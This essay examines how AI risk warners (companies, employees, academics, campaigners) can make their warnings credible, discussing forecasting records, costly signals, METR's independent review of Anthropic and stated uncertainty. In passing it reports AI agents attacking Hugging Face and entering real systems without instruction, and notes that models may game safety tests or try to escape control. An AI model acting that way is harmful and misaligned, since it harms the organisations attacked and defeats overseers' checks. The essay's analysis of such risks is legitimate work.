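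Giving a probability as a number instead of in words can sometimes protect a speaker's credibility. The psychologists Sarah Jenkins and Adam Harris showed people predictions of hazards that then seemed to turn out wrong. Speakers who had called an event improbable kept more credibility after it happened if they had used a number. The number made no clear difference when a speaker had called an event likely and it did not happen. A campaigner who says disaster is likely therefore can't count on a percentage to protect her credibility if the disaster doesn't happen.

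Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publish more of their forecasting record than most people who warn about AI. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts since 2018, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) continues the list. The table gives their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, meaning the dates by which they think there is a 50% chance that such AI will exist.

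| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a corrected model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI programming than they had expected |

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they gave a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that such AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They admitted that in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now thought it had.

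The group also publishes its mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported an error in a graph they had shared with the scenario. AI's progress on long programming tasks was 1.04 times as fast as their model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph showed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added that China had not merged its AI projects, although the scenario had predicted it would, and that the team might have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming its earlier views.

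This openness exposed the group to misleading coverage. When it moved its dates back in the winter, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* made the change sound like a postponed doomsday. According to the group, several newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely, 2027, with its new median. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60% chance that the event will come later.

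The group caused some of the confusion itself by naming the scenario after its most likely year. The full title of the November update says an "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 "after all", which is much more definite than 35 to 65%. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so if governments slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

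Many forecasters don't give probabilities for their predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. This record is unusually honest, but without probabilities a reader can't tell whether getting 48% right is good, since the predictions might have been easy or hard. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same problem about Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", because only some of the company's statements sound as if they mean a chance above 50%. If the systems don't arrive on time, readers won't know how wrong the forecast was.

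Specific forecasts fail more often than vague ones. Lifland accepts this in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), but argues that working through a future in detail is useful even when that future is unlikely.

### Accepting a cost

A costly signal is an act or statement that requires a sacrifice an insincere speaker would not make. Suppose the attention from a false warning is worth $1 million to an insincere employee, while a sincere one thinks her warning might save many lives and would give up $5 million to make people listen. If speaking means giving up $2 million in shares, only the sincere employee will do it. If it means giving up only $100,000, both will speak, and the sacrifice won't help listeners tell who is sincere.

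Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They focused mainly on how governments and companies can show one another their intentions. Following the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, they distinguish four kinds of signal by when and how the sender incurs a loss.

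| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if she breaks her word | A company publicly promises to stop training a model if it fails a named test |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to get it back | An employee gives up her shares in order to speak |
| Instalment cost | A little at a time, for as long as the commitment lasts | A company lets inspectors work in its offices every year |
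| Reducible cost | At the start, but she can earn it back | A company pays to build a model whose reasoning people can follow, which customers may later value |

A promise that limits what the speaker can do later works only if somebody notices when she breaks it and can penalise her. A sunk cost needs no enforcement, but once she has paid it, it gives her no reason to keep behaving well. Costs paid in instalments do give her a continuing reason, although she can stop paying them. Companies can most easily accept a reducible cost, which they can recoup over time, but cynics can also most easily dismiss it as an investment.

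Evidence from solar energy suggests that people respond to such sacrifices. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns that used local volunteers to persuade residents to buy solar panels. Volunteers who had bought panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. These buyers may also have been more enthusiastic or persuasive, but follow-up experiments supported the idea that residents saw the purchase as proof that the volunteers believed in solar panels.

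In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a signal of this kind. Both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A company that trains more slowly can lose its lead. But outsiders did not know how much either company had slowed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its past rate, but that estimate was for the following month, and Anthropic may still have been going more slowly than it could have. Listeners should give little weight to a sacrifice when they cannot tell how large it is.

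Even a large, visible sacrifice shows only that the speaker believes the warning. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was good evidence that he was not repeating a marketing line, but sincere people can be wrong about AI, and he had no special knowledge of what future models would do.

### Letting outsiders test the claim

When outsiders can check a claim, the speaker's sincerity matters less, as with the unit distance proof. Such checks work best when the person being checked does not choose or pay the checker. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly chose some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid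 them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The system changed several things at once, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of who paid the auditors.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR's staff employee-like access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies. It cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free computing from them. It needs Anthropic's permission to see anything confidential, so its funding is more independent than its work.

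An evaluator's freedom to publish matters as much as who pays it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto or edit it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only minor points after the company commented. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed.

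The terms were better by November, when METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement on the central point. The new *AI 2027* forecast also relies heavily on that judgement.

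Some evidence suggests that this trust is reasonable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access would have had a reason to leave that out. After reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with a list of the differences, so readers could see what the company's response had altered.

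Outsiders can't check a claim that is too vague. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies rarely make standardised claims about safety and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself, so that people can argue about it and develop standards.

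### Disclosing interests

When people who warn about AI disclose what they stand to gain, their listeners don't have to guess. METR has disclosed its social ties as well as its finances. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges praises the candour but uses the admission as evidence that METR is not independent, pointing out that an accountant generally could not audit people she had lived with or dated.

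Experiments suggest this reaction is common. In 2002 Samena Chaudhry and colleagues sent readers of the *British Medical Journal* the same short paper with different declarations of interest. Readers found it less believable and less interesting when the researchers declared a financial stake in the company concerned. That may be the right response to a biased paper, but a speaker who discloses her interests when her rivals don't disclose theirs will look like the only one with a conflict of interest.

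Disclosure also leaves the bias in place and can make it worse, as it did in the coin-jar experiment. Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain later found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. This pressure was weaker when people could decide in private.

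A disclosure is more useful when it tells listeners what the speaker has done about a conflict of interest. "I own shares in Anthropic" gives them a reason for doubt, which the speaker can remove by selling the shares before writing and saying so. METR's refusal of company money does more for its credibility than its admission about friendships, because a friendship is much harder to give up.

### Stating uncertainty

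People who warn about AI may fear that admitting doubt will make them sound weak. The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested that fear in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the true number might be higher or lower.

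People noticed the uncertainty, but it barely reduced their trust in the figure or its source. The small loss came mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a range. Listeners seem to take a range as a sign that someone has measured the uncertainty, whereas "it could be higher or lower" is true of almost any number. On this evidence, a speaker would do better to say "between 5 and 20%" than "perhaps around 10%, but nobody really knows".

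The experiments used facts that statisticians count every month, reported by sources with no obvious motive. A range for the chance of an AI catastrophe depends much more on judgement, so some listeners may see it as false precision. Opponents can also quote only the low end of the range.

Estimates tend to lose their ranges as news spreads. METR estimated Anthropic's speed at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) kept "around twice" and dropped the range. At 1.3 times, the case for expecting expert-level AI by 2027 would be much weaker.

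### Departing from what listeners expect

In 1997, Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum published an analysis of American survey data on whom people trusted about environmental risks. People tended to trust sources they saw as knowledgeable, open and honest, and caring. For companies, concern and care mattered most; for citizens' groups, knowledge and expertise; and for government, commitment. Each group seemed to gain the most trust by showing the quality people thought it lacked.

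This was a survey, so people may have decided that a company cared because they already trusted it. But a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken supports the general idea. Students read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment, and found it more persuasive when they had reason to expect him to side with business.

METR's review is a recent example from AI. METR's staff study how developers might lose control of AI, and several of its donors also fund work on catastrophic risk, so people would expect it to warn of danger. But METR said the risk from the July models was low, which should make its concern about the early-warning threshold easier to believe.

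Such surprises, like other admissions, lose their value if speakers plan them. A campaigner who says a particular model is harmless also takes a risk, because her supporters may feel betrayed and her opponents will quote her whenever she warns about another model.

### Pooling judgement

Agreement among people with different interests is stronger evidence than agreement among people who share the same interests. The International AI Safety Report tries to provide this stronger evidence. The report, led by Yoshua Bengio, began with a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Nearly 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The governments commented on drafts, but the experts had the final say. A second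 edition followed in February 2026.

The report does not require its contributors to agree. In 2025 it said that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought the chance was modest but the harm would be great enough to deserve attention. This gives politicians a fair picture of the field but is less helpful to someone who wants a single probability.

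Nobody seems to have tested whether the report makes people more willing to believe warnings about AI. The closest evidence comes from research on climate change. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those participants became slightly more convinced of this and more worried, but no more supportive of public action. Experts have no comparable agreement about AI, so the effect would probably be smaller.

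Large panels are slow, and the second edition came out five months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The report's team has published shorter updates between editions, but an urgent warning will usually have to come from someone else. Panels can also understate a danger, as the climate panel did with sea level. Many experts contribute, but a sceptic can point out that Bengio was not neutral when he took charge, because he had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

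### Rewriting a vague warning

Several of these methods can fit into a single statement. Imagine a campaigner who has been telling reporters that "rogue AI could soon bring down the internet". She could say this instead:

> I think there is a 15% chance that, before the end of 2027, AI agents will break into at least 100 organisations in one week without anyone telling them to. I will count this only if a national cybersecurity agency confirms it. My main evidence is that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in 2026, and that models from three other companies also entered real systems during tests. Against that, no known incident came close to 100 organisations, and the companies have promised tighter controls. I run a campaign group that receives more donations when people are frightened. I will lower my figure to 8% if no incident has reached ten organisations by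 the end of June 2027, and raise it to 40% if one has.

People most often leave out the last two sentences. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the predictions in a well-known 2024 essay on AI, similarly states in advance what evidence would reverse each grade. Such promises stop a speaker from treating every event as support for what she already thought.

They also let listeners check whether her numbers fit together. If q is the chance she gives to the smaller incident happening by June, her present figure should be the average of her two future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

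0.40q + 0.08(1 − q) = 0.15, which gives q ≈ 0.22.

So she should think there is about a 22% chance of an incident affecting ten organisations by then. If she tells another reporter that such an incident is almost certain, one of her estimates must be wrong.

Suppose someone who warns about AI puts the chance of a large attack by the end of 2027 at 15%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If the attack doesn't happen, her Brier score (lower is better) will be about 0.02 and the sceptic's will be 0.0001. If it does, she will score 0.72 and the sceptic 0.98. A single forecast can't show which of them has better judgement, so she needs to make many, including some about smaller and nearer events.

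Her new statement is about 20 times as long as the old one, and reporters may ignore it. Alarming language does attract attention. Claire Robertson and colleagues studied thousands of headline tests by the news website Upworthy and found in 2023 that each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%. The effect is small, and the study did not compare vague headlines with precise ones, so the campaigner may lose less attention than she fears. Hubinger's 10% appeared in a headline without its ten-year period, so she can also put the essentials in one short sentence that is hard to cut, such as "a 15% chance by the end of 2027".

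### Companies, employees, academics and campaigners

These methods are not equally available to everyone.

| Speaker | What listeners suspect | Most promising method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Advertising, or a wish for rules that hurt rivals | Outside tests, with a right to publish agreed in advance | Trade secrets and legal risk |
| Employee | A grudge, or loyalty to the employer | Giving up money to speak, and describing what she saw | Confidentiality |
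| Academic | A wish for grants or press coverage | Publishing methods that others can repeat | No access to unreleased models |
| Campaigner | That she would warn whatever the evidence | Dated forecasts, and saying when a danger is small | Little evidence of her own |

Companies have the best information, but their claims also most need outside confirmation. Employees know almost as much but often cannot say it publicly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI limited how far Kokotajlo could speculate in public while he worked there, and he did not publish a promised sequel to an earlier forecast during that time. He published it only after he left, when he could no longer see what the company was building.

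Academics find it hard to be both independent and well informed. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* points out that companies often deny outside researchers the access they need. Independent researchers can still test products that are already on sale, but not models that a company keeps to itself. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the companies improved it.

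How academics describe their work also matters. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises language researchers who talk to reporters to explain what words such as "reason" mean in their field and to describe the test behind a claim. He admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees AI. He also suggests talking about older successes such as spam filters, which show how long research takes to become useful and make the researcher's own field look good.

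Campaigners start with the least credibility, but they can gain some by being selective. The campaigner who warned about all 100 models, of which 10 were dangerous, could have investigated them and publicly cleared 60 of the 90 safe ones. Her warnings would then have covered only 40 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. A model she warned about would have had a 25% chance of being dangerous, up from 10% when she warned about every model.
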